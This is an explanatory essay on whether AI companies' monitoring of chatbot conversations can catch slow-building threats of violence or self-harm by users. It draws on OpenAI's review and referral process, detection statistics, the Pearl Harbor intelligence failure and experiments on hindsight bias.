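# Can monitoring of AI conversations detect slow-building threats in advance?

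## What monitors of AI conversations look for and how they work

Companies that run AI chatbots check conversations for signs that a user may commit violence or self-harm. Software does most of the checking and trained staff do the rest; together they make up the *monitor*. It looks for *cues*, meaning remarks or requests that may bear on whether a user will do harm: a question about a gun, a grievance against an employer, a sentence about not being around next year. When the monitor decides that a message, a conversation or an account needs attention, that decision is an *alert*. A few alerts end in a *referral*, a report to the police that nobody asked the company to make. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. (Misbehaviour by AI systems themselves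 is a separate subject, with monitors of its own.)

After an attack, investigators and journalists reread the attacker's messages, and the signs often look obvious. The person who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had discussed ideas of mass violence with ChatGPT for months, according to an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones that Dupré (2026) described in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*. But anyone who reads the messages now knows the outcome, which tends to make it seem more foreseeable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. The question for monitoring is whether, before the attack, anything in the messages set this user apart from all the others who wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

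### Explicit threats and slow-building ones

Some threats are clear from a single message. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went, described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility, and claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, according to 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, on the South Korean news site iNews24. OpenAI reviewed the conversation and told the FBI, Florida investigators arrested him, and he later pleaded guilty. His lawyer said that he had owned no guns, which left some doubt about what he could have done, but there was much less doubt that the conversation needed review, because one message included both a victim and a deadline.

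A *slow-building threat* is violence or self-harm that develops over weeks or longer. Those that are hard to detect leave only *dispersed cues*, which are individually weak, scattered over many messages or conversations, and worrying only when seen together. For example, a user might complain in March about a manager who humiliated him, ask in April when an office building's reception desk closes, and ask in May for help with a letter telling his sister where he keeps his papers. Together, these messages might point to a plan for violence, but each could also have an ordinary explanation, such as a bad job, a delivery to make, or a wish to keep his paperwork in order.

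Slow-building threats are hard to spot when no single message is enough to identify them, but some can be identified from one message. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer arrested on the accusation that he had spent two months talking with ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. If the accusation is accurate, he stated his plan openly, and a monitor that judged each message separately might well have caught it.

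### From automated flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's monitoring process, which begins with software that analyses what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless), reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Hash-matching and blocklists find only what somebody has already listed. A classifier that scores one message at a time would let through all three requests in the invented example above. A reasoning model could in principle weigh them together if it received all three, but OpenAI's post does not specify how much of a user's history any of the tools receives. The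 company also acts on reports from users and other outsiders, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

Once the software flags a conversation or an account, trained reviewers assess the exchange itself, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They have limited access to information about the user. OpenAI says it uses people at this point because the software may pick up something of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. A reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for more detailed review.

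OpenAI's reviewers judge both whether a user has violated its policies, which depends on what has already happened in the chat, and whether the user may carry out an act of violence, which requires predicting what they will do outside it. Someone who tries to trick the chatbot into writing bomb instructions out of boredom breaks the rules but may be no danger to anyone. The man with the office building and the letter to his sister may be a threat even though he has broken no rule.

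If reviewers find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately, and the user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, those with indicators of serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk in these cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a standard whose details have changed over time.

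OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT instead directs people to crisis lines. Since the autumn of 2025, OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat automatically when someone shows signs of fixating on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, appears to use a similar process of flagging chats, having people review them and contacting the police. The evidence is a Florida arrest report about alleged threats against a sheriff's office, summarised in Tech Times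 UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

### One conversation, one account, one person

Cues can be dispersed within a single conversation, across several conversations on one account, or across several accounts belonging to one person. Each case requires different monitoring tools.

Within a single conversation, all the material is in one place, and the task is to interpret later requests in light of earlier remarks. A question about medicine doses is more worrying if the user wrote an hour earlier that she could not go on. Chatbot safeguards have been less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. That failure concerns the chatbot's replies, not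 the alerts that reach reviewers, but it occurs in the same kind of long conversation in which a slow-building threat would develop.

To detect a threat that builds across conversations, a system has to carry earlier cues forward. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier safety-relevant remarks. ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In the company's internal tests, which simulated high-risk users over several conversations, its updates improved the rate of safe responses by 52% where the danger was to other people and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. These tests measured how ChatGPT answered, not how often a human reviewer would have received an alert or how many harmless users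 would have set one off. If a note expires after some weeks, it also cannot help with a plan that takes longer to develop.

Linking conversations across accounts is even harder, because the company must first establish that the accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI says that it may extend a ban to a user's other accounts and that it takes steps to detect new ones, but it doesn't explain how. If a user moves to another company's chatbot, the first company has no new conversations to link to the earlier ones.

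A longer chat history can make a harmless user look dangerous. Over a year of chats, almost anyone will mention a quarrel, a violent film and a bad night, and ask about medicines. The further back a monitor looks, the more of these it can combine into something that resembles a plan, and the more private material it has to go through. Only measurement can show whether longer histories separate dangerous users from harmless ones better than short histories do.

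### Hits, misses and false alarms

The terms for measuring this, *signal* and *noise*, come from the general study of detection. Signal is evidence that points to the harm that is actually coming, and noise is the surrounding material that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. A sentence's wording alone doesn't determine which it is, because "I could kill him" could come from one user who will attack someone and from ten thousand who won't.

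Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor covers 10,010 users, of whom 10 are going to do serious harm. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Going to do harm (10 users) | Not going to do harm (10,000 users) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit: 8 | False alarm: 100 |
| **No alert** | Miss: 2 | Correct silence: 9,900 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous users for whom the monitor raises an alert, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless users for whom it raises one, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern a dangerous user, here 8 out of 108, or about 7%. Although the monitor leaves 99% of harmless users alone, 93% of its alerts are wrong. Precision is low because the *base rate*, the frequency of the harm in the whole population, is only about one in a thousand in this example. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening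 ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to medical testing, where even a very good test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

In that footnote, OpenAI defines precision as how often flagged conversations "really are unsafe". The table above instead counts people who go on to do harm, so high precision by OpenAI's definition doesn't show how well a classifier predicts harm. For example, the company estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that flagged exactly those conversations would have perfect precision by OpenAI's definition, but its precision in predicting self-harm would be lower unless all 1,500 people went on to harm themselves.

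Most detectors of this kind produce a score and raise an alert when it passes a chosen threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold might let the monitor catch 9 of the 10 dangerous users instead of 8, but raise the number of false alarms from 100 to 500. Raising the threshold might cut false alarms to 10 but increase misses from 2 to 5. One alert in three would then be correct, but half of the dangerous users would go unnoticed. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the monitor needs better evidence, meaning cues or combinations of cues that distinguish dangerous users from harmless ones.

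The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. Four hundred extra false alarms are tolerable if each takes a reviewer five minutes, but much less so if each sends police to someone's home. This is a reason to work in stages, with a low threshold for the software and a high one for referral. If reviewers in the example throw out 90 of the 100 false alarms and keep 7 of the 8 hits, 17 cases remain, 7 of them dangerous, and precision rises from 7% to about 41%. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, and reviewers cannot catch the 2 dangerous users the software missed because they never see those conversations. Staged review also needs enough reviewers, since a lower threshold mostly lengthens the queue for a team that is already behind. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing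 material in millions of messages.

The four outcomes don't account for *lead time*, the interval between an alert and the harm it warns of. An alert ten minutes before an attack counts as a hit in the table, though it may save nobody. When cues are dispersed, lead time trades off against precision, because waiting for the fourth or fifth cue makes an alert more likely to be correct but leaves fewer days to act on it.

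Real cases are also hard to sort into the table. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his queries without ChatGPT's replies. If he never hurts anyone, it will remain unclear whether the referral prevented a killing or was a false alarm. The same problem applies to OpenAI's total of more than 200 referrals. As Rijo points out, the company did not disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from, how many led to arrests, or how the figure compares with earlier quarters. The total combines hits and false alarms at the last stage of the process, with no way to separate them, and leaves out misses. OpenAI has promised a first safety report for early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include.

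### Three questions to ask of a missed warning

Any monitor that has to pick a few dangerous cases out of many harmless ones faces the same difficulties, whether it is a naval intelligence office, an FBI task force or a classifier. Three questions help us judge whether a threat could have been detected in advance.

*What could the watcher see at the time?* This includes only the messages that had reached the people or programs judging them, not anything discovered later. A cue in a second account does not count as seen if nobody had linked that account to the first. It is fair to ask whether somebody should have linked the accounts, but that is a criticism of the system, not the reviewer.

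Finding out how many harmless cases looked like an attacker's requires a comparison group of people who showed similar cues but did no harm. The attacker's messages alone are not enough, however alarming they are. If nine in ten users who wrote such messages went on to attack someone, the monitor failed badly, but if only one in fifty thousand did, the messages were nearly useless for deciding whom the police should visit.

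*Was the warning early and specific enough to act on?* The Florida messages identified a victim and set a deadline, and the police could act on both. Even a well-founded suspicion that some user is becoming dangerous gives the police no specific person to protect and no deadline.

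## Pearl Harbor: warning signs among misleading ones

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from a Japanese carrier fleet attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. More than 2,400 Americans died (National WWII Museum, *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages and Washington expected war in the Pacific, yet the attack took the base by surprise. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote the classic study of how this happened, *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Other writers had looked for negligence or a plot, but Wohlstetter reconstructed the evidence as officials had seen it before the attack and found that the danger was much less obvious then than it seemed afterwards.

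### What officials knew and what competed with it

American officials knew a great deal before the attack. Their best source was decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, code-named MAGIC. The Navy history *Pearl Harbor: Why, How, Fleet Salvage and Final Appraisal* records that in one of these, from September 1941, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into areas and report on the ships there. Radio operators also followed the Japanese fleets from the pattern of their transmissions, even when nobody could read the messages. In late November, talks between the two countries broke down, and the Navy heard that two Japanese task forces were gathering in the South China Sea and in the Mandates, a group of Japanese-held islands in the Pacific. In the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, L. B. Kirkpatrick quotes Wohlstetter's judgement that the United States had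 never had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy".

Most of that intelligence pointed away from Hawaii. Some reports suggested an advance into South-East Asia, and others an attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. News of the war in Europe competed for the same officials' attention. Many of the signs that misled analysts about Pearl Harbor were accurate evidence of Japan's other plans, which included attacks on Malaya and the Philippines within a day of the raid on Hawaii. Analysts watching the south correctly listed the British and Dutch targets, but none of their last-minute estimates included Pearl Harbor.

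Individual pieces of evidence could be read in several ways. In hindsight, the September message to Honolulu looks like a bombing plan, but it could also be read as a request for better-organised reports, because the consulate had been reporting the movements of warships since at least January. In Wohlstetter's account, people tended to settle such doubts in favour of what they already expected. Earlier alerts made the harmless reading even more natural, because American forces had gone through three, the last two on 25 July and 16 October 1941, and no attack had followed any of them.

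No person or agency ever had all the evidence at one time, either, according to Kirkpatrick's review for the CIA. The few officials who saw the MAGIC messages saw them briefly and had no chance to go back over them, and each assumed that the others were drawing the same conclusions. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, after July 1941 Washington sent nothing directly from MAGIC to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from Hawaii, probably to keep its codebreaking secret.

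The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, blamed planners' preoccupation with a few familiar dangers, which he called "a poverty of expectations." This can't be the whole explanation, because in March 1941 two commanders in Hawaii, Major General Frederick Martin and Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, had named air attack as the main threat to the islands. Yet Kimmel told the Army Pearl Harbor Board in 1944 that no intelligence had given him reason to expect one, according to the board's *Critical Period*. Both statements can be true, because an officer may know that a kind of attack is possible without having evidence that one is coming.

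Intelligence officers use *strategic warning* to mean notice that a kind of attack is becoming likely, but that doesn't give the time, place or target. *Tactical warning* is notice of a particular attack, specific enough to stop it. The messages that Washington sent to Hawaii and the Philippines on 24, 27 and 29 November gave strategic warning of war with Japan, but Kimmel received no tactical warning of a raid on Pearl Harbor.

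Northridge, in a CIA article also called *Pearl Harbor*, describes an American professor who told a public audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and would raid Hawaii as a diversion. He had no secret information and relied on newspapers and what he had seen of the Japanese army. That same weekend, a panel of officials, journalists and area experts agreed that the United States was unlikely to be at war in the Pacific soon. Northridge concludes that most Americans misjudged Japan because they stereotyped it as too weak and too well-mannered to attack. That may be right, but the professor's forecast is weak evidence for it. When enough people make forecasts, someone will get the date right, and nobody counted the forecasts that named other dates or targets.

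### The silent carriers, before and after

Reports on the location of Japan's aircraft carriers show how much the meaning of one piece of evidence can change. On 26 November 1941 the American naval command in the Philippines reported that the carriers still seemed to be in home waters, around Sasebo and Kure. From the next morning, listeners picked up no transmissions they could attribute to the carriers. Intelligence reports over the following days included the line "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters." On 1 December the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers were in port.

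Ships in harbour have little need of long-range radio, so that reading was sensible, but a fleet crossing an ocean for a surprise attack also keeps silent. Martin and Bellinger had written in March that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii "with no prior warning from our intelligence service". The Navy therefore had a second explanation on file, but its analysts in Washington believed the fleet hadn't moved because they had no sign that it had.

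After the attack on 7 December, the Japanese carriers' radio silence looked like the best clue. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor* (2025) describes four carriers as "ominously unaccounted for" in the days before the raid. On 1 December, though, the Office of Naval Intelligence in Washington thought it knew where the carriers were, and their silence was consistent with that. In Hawaii, Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, left the main carrier divisions off his location sheet dated 1 December and told Kimmel that he did not know where they were. By his own later account, Kimmel still saw no reason to expect a raid. He knew the carriers were unaccounted for, but the word "ominously" reflects knowledge of the attack that followed. Psychologists have since reproduced this effect of hindsight on judgement in experiments.

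### The warning decision rebuilt with probabilities

Even if silence fitted both explanations, an analyst could have asked how likely each was and whether the worse one justified an alert. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) demonstrates this approach with an imaginary analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division, starting ten days before the attack. The analyst gives each possible target a probability, revises it as evidence arrives, estimates how soon the carriers could reach each place, and weighs the downsides of an alert against the harm from an attack without warning.

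They took the starting probabilities from their reading of what officials wrote at the time, then adjusted them for the collapse of the talks and the report of the two task forces. They estimated the costs and response times themselves.

| Possible target | Probability before the two reports | Probability after | Cost of an attack without warning (Oahu = 1) | Time needed to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
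| Oahu | 6.2% | 9.5% | 1 | 2 days |
| Manila Bay | 55.3% | 85.5% | 0.1 | 2 days |
| Thailand | 17.6% | 1.6% | 0.0001 | half a day |
| Kuriles | 14.5% | 0.1% | 0.001 | half a day |
| Borneo | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.01 | 7 days |
| Singapore/Kra | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 7 days |

Manila Bay, in the Philippines, is nine times as likely a target as Oahu. But multiplying each probability by the damage listed beside it gives Oahu a slightly higher expected loss, 0.095 against 0.086. An analyst who reports only the most likely target would leave out the one with the highest expected loss.

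Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely the evidence, here radio silence, is under each. Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that, if at least one listening station was working, a silent half-day had a probability of 0.8 with the carriers in home waters, 0.8 on the open Pacific, 0.5 near a target and 0.2 near China or the Mandates. The ratio between home waters and the open ocean is 1, so on these numbers silence could not distinguish Washington's belief that the carriers were in home waters from the truth that they were on the open ocean. The ratio between the open ocean and the Mandates is 4, so each silent half-day quadrupled the odds that the carriers were on the open ocean rather than near the Mandates. A fleet bound for Manila would soon have come close to the Philippines, where silence was less likely. As the silence continued, the probability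 of an imminent attack on Manila therefore fell, while the probability of one on Oahu slowly rose.

By 6 December the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week had risen to only 2.5%. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that an analyst using this method would not have predicted Pearl Harbor, because the starting probability was too low for ten days of silence to raise it enough.

The method nevertheless produces an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the fleet needed two days to respond. The reason is the costs. They put the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of an unwarned attack. Leaving the timing aside, an alert is then worth its price whenever

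probability of attack × 1 > 0.00001,

that is, whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 100,000. They argue that even on 5 December a half-percent chance of an attack within four days was a serious risk, and that ordering the fleet to sea might have been worthwhile if officials thought it cheap enough.

How much this proves about 1941 depends on the costs assigned to an alert and to a missed attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no discussion by the commanders of how the two compared, and they say that only their own sense of history justifies the costs they chose. They also chose them knowing which target Japan had hit. The silence also affected the date of the alert less than one might expect. The calculation for 27 November, when the silence had barely begun, already put the best time for an Oahu alert six and a half days later, and the continued silence did not change that.

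Their treatment of false alarms is more of a problem for anyone who wants to borrow the method. They assume that the attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never wrong. They also assume that each alert has the same fixed cost, however many came before it. That may not hold for Pearl Harbor, because American forces had already gone through three alerts, which may have made people slower to react in December.

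### Were the signals drowned, missing or ignored?

Wohlstetter's explanation is that the relevant evidence was hard to pick out from the irrelevant evidence around it. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) is more pessimistic, arguing that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures because evidence is ambiguous, judgement wavers, and organisations let their reforms decay. In his view, leaders often dismiss correct estimates, which makes the failure theirs as much as the analysts'. The usual remedies also cause problems. For instance, analysts who always report the worst case raise more false alarms, which can make later warnings less convincing. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Their chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and could no longer persuade his colleagues when he was right in October.

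Betts also tells a joke about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of having been wrong only twice. Because war rarely starts in any given year, the official was nearly always right, but his forecasts were useless as warnings. A successful warning can look mistaken, because an attacker who learns that he has lost surprise may call off the attack. For the same reason, it may never be clear whether the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI referred would have carried out an attack.

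Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway and argued, against Wohlstetter, that good signals about Pearl Harbor were missing rather than hidden among misleading ones. The strongest support for this is Parker's (2013) *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history for the National Security Agency. The Navy had intercepted Japanese naval messages in the autumn of 1941 but had too few codebreakers and linguists, and it assigned most of them to diplomatic traffic. Nobody translated the naval messages until 1945. They pointed to a large carrier force with an objective somewhere in the Pacific, far from both Indochina and the Philippines. Parker thinks a clearer picture of the build-up might have averted the disaster.

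The translators of 1945 knew what the force had been for, so the messages may have seemed plainer to them than they would have in 1941. Still, Parker's evidence changes the picture of what analysts could see before the attack. Analysts cannot overlook a signal among noise if it is in a code that nobody has broken. Wohlstetter partly concedes this point when she adds that officials lacked the date, the hour and an accurate idea of Japanese capabilities.

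In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, asked what was different when warning succeeded. Before Midway, in June 1942, Joseph Rochefort's codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor supplied specific information about Japanese plans. Rochefort also convinced Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor as fleet commander, that he could trust the analysis, according to *Pearl Harbor and Midway*. Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) likewise stresses that the commanders understood the forecasts and acted on them. Dahl finds the same pattern in terrorist plots, including a foiled attack on New York in 1993. He argues that precise tactical warning stops attacks when decision makers are willing to act on it, and that clever analysts who "connect the dots" rarely stop them. Before the bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, officials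 knew the enemy was hostile but had no specific information.

Comparing failures with successes lets Dahl learn more than he could from Pearl Harbor alone, but it can't fully separate his two conditions. Between December and June the Americans gained both better information and commanders who had just seen what happens when a warning fails. A review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly finds the Midway comparison convincing but several shorter cases cursory, and objects that Dahl examines the 1973 Arab attack on Israel only from the American perspective.

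Each explanation calls for a different fix to a monitoring system. If misleading signs hid the evidence, the company needs to better sort the data it already holds. If the evidence was missing, sorting won't help, and the company would have to collect or keep more data, which would reduce privacy. If managers received a good warning and did nothing, neither change would have helped. For Pearl Harbor, the untranslated messages make the "missing" explanation stronger than Wohlstetter allowed, although her account of how officials read the evidence they did have still holds. Dahl's finding is a problem for detecting slow-building threats from dispersed cues, because a monitor would have to piece those cues together. At best, the monitor might give something like strategic warning that a person seems to be growing more dangerous but has not named a victim or a date.

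### From one fleet to millions of users

Japan hid its plans by keeping its carriers' radios silent and running an elaborate deception programme, whereas many chatbot users confide in the chatbot. The analyst in Florida volunteered his victim, his deadline and a list of weapons, which is better tactical warning than any American office had in 1941. A company can't rely on such disclosures, because a user who suspects that reviewers may read the chat can leave out the plan or go elsewhere. Analysts expect a carrier fleet to transmit, but a user's silence would be a poor clue because most people who stop asking a chatbot about guns have probably just lost interest.

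Some plans also don't exist yet when the worrying messages arrive. Japanese leaders settled on the Pearl Harbor raid only at the last minute. Similarly, a user who writes angrily about a manager in March may not decide to act until May, so even the most careful reading of the March messages couldn't uncover that decision.

The difference in numbers is more serious. In 1941 the Navy was watching one fleet of a country it already expected to fight, and had to work out where and when that fleet would strike. A chatbot company watches millions of people, nearly all of whom will never attack anyone. In the invented group of 10,010 users, 10 of them dangerous, the base rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times Blum and Paté-Cornell's threshold of 1 in 100,000. Their rule would therefore call for an alert on every user before anyone had typed a word. Ten thousand of those alerts would be false,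 whereas the Navy risked disrupting only one training schedule by following the rule.

The company has many cases to compare, which Wohlstetter's officials lacked. It can look up how many other users asked the same questions and, where it can find out what happened to them, how many did harm. December 1941 happened only once, so nobody can count how often carriers that had stopped transmitting would turn out to be in port.

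### Responses arranged beforehand

Wohlstetter did not think that better intelligence would remove the uncertainty. "Our plans must work without it," she wrote of certainty, so people should decide in advance what they will do when the signs are ambiguous. This can't wait because, as Schelling wrote in his foreword, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), people fail to act until they are sure that the occasion calls for it, and by then it is usually too late.

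General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, received a warning of war but had no agreed response to it. He took the danger to be sabotage. On the morning of the attack, his planes were parked wing to wing on the airfield ramps, where they were easy to guard but also easy to bomb. If a plan had tied any warning of war to particular steps, such as dispersing the planes and sending out patrols, Short would not have had to guess the target correctly.

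Blum and Paté-Cornell build this idea into their method. Each type of alert corresponds to a response that planners have already worked out, with a known cost and lead time. A chatbot company could likewise fix the steps of its staged review in advance, sending a message that offers a crisis line on fairly weak evidence and calling the police only on evidence close to tactical warning. Reviewers would then not have to work out the right response at the last minute from an ambiguous transcript.

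Even responses that take little effort have drawbacks. If a company shows the crisis line to everyone who mentions a bad night, users may learn to scroll past it, and reviewers who open a thousand harmless chats in a row may read the next one less carefully.

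## Experiments on judging events after the outcome is known

Wohlstetter noted that a signal looks clear once the disaster has happened. Psychologists can test for this effect, though not on the officials of 1941, by giving two groups of people the same evidence and telling only one group how events turned out. Baruch Fischhoff devised experiments of this kind for his doctorate in Jerusalem in the early 1970s. In the *Hindsight bias* part of his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, he names Wohlstetter's study as a strong influence.

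### Four endings to one war

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes three experiments. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar war, which the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The passage contained reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave fighters in mountains that suited their raids, and the older British commanders were used to war on the plains. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating the outcome, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage.

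| Outcome | Average estimate by readers who did not know the outcome | Average estimate by readers who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, readers who were told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than readers who were told no outcome. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the informed readers called the reported outcome certain.

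Beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage included a sentence saying that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, readers who believed the British had won rated that sentence 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The same thing could happen with cues in a chat. If a user asks for help with a letter to his sister about his papers, the request will seem more important to someone who knows that he later attacked his office.

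The readers might have learned something from the outcome, so these results don't prove that they made a mistake. Fischhoff therefore told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, nearly the same rise as before. Most of this effect came from three of the four events. For the Gurkha war, the average rise was about one point, which Fischhoff put down to chance.

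In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the probabilities that other students had given without knowing the outcome. Guessers who knew the outcome themselves gave higher figures for it than guessers who did not in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. Their task was much like that of someone who reads an attacker's messages after the attack and asks what the company's reviewers must have thought of them.

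### Misremembered forecasts, inevitability and foreseeability

People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. These included Nixon meeting Mao at least once, and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Some time after the visits, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given, or to reconstruct any they couldn't remember.

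About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart, although this difference has only borderline statistical significance. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened. For those, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, compared with about half expected by chance.

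As a result, the students forgot how often events had surprised them. By their own account, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance took place. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had taken place. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people who forget their surprises have less reason to improve their methods, though they did not test this.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three effects: *memory distortion*, which is misremembering an earlier judgment; *inevitability*, the belief that events could not have gone any other way; and *foreseeability*, the belief that one saw the outcome coming. Researchers can check for memory distortion by comparing what a person remembers predicting with their written forecast. They assess inevitability by asking whether any other outcome was possible, and foreseeability by asking whether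 the person could have predicted the one that occurred.

Suppose a reviewer rates a chat as low-risk and the user later attacks someone. The reviewer may remember having rated it as medium-risk, may decide that the user was always going to attack, or may feel that the attack was obvious from the chat. A reviewer can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, if the user had a firm plan but never mentioned it, the attack may have been close to inevitable but impossible to foresee from the messages. Roese and Vohs cite experiments in which these three kinds of belief varied separately, but they call the evidence sparse.

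Hindsight may also distort estimates of lead time. In *Hindsight bias redefined* (Fessel, Epstude and Roese, 2009), people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome while events unfolded, then reconstructed those estimates once they knew the ending. They remembered having been unsure and reproduced the pattern in which their confidence had grown, but they placed each increase too early. Each sequence of events lasted less than a minute. If the same error occurs with a chat history of several months, a reader who knows an attack followed would believe the danger became clear weeks before it did.

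### Outcome bias and legitimate learning

Knowing how a decision turned out can distort people's judgment of the decision, even when everyone agrees on the odds. This is called *outcome bias*, and it differs from hindsight bias, which distorts estimates of how likely or foreseeable something was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to people, told them the results, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each choice. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker.

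One case, as worded in a later survey called *Outcome bias*, concerned a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The supplement to *Outcome Bias: Replication and extensions* gives the original participants' average ratings of this decision, on a scale with negative numbers for bad decisions. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. The gap was much smaller, 1.00 against 0.75, when the patient had made the choice. The physician and the raters both knew about the 8% risk, so the result of one operation should not have changed the raters' view of the decision.

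Critics of a chat reviewer can show the same biases. A critic shows outcome bias by calling the reviewer careless because a user became violent, while accepting that only one in 5,000 users with a similar history does. A critic who insists that the history made violence likely may instead have hindsight bias.

But people are often right to change their minds after learning an outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next is blue seems to be 50%. If the next ball is blue, that is evidence about the mix, and the estimate should rise above 50%. If every mix was equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives 4/7, or about 57%.

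The same is true of cues in conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 earlier users made the same combination of requests and one of them attacked somebody. Now another user makes those requests and carries out an attack. The company should roughly double its estimate of the danger, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. But the reviewer still had no good reason to expect the attack, since even by the new estimate 9,999 of every 10,000 users who make these requests are harmless.

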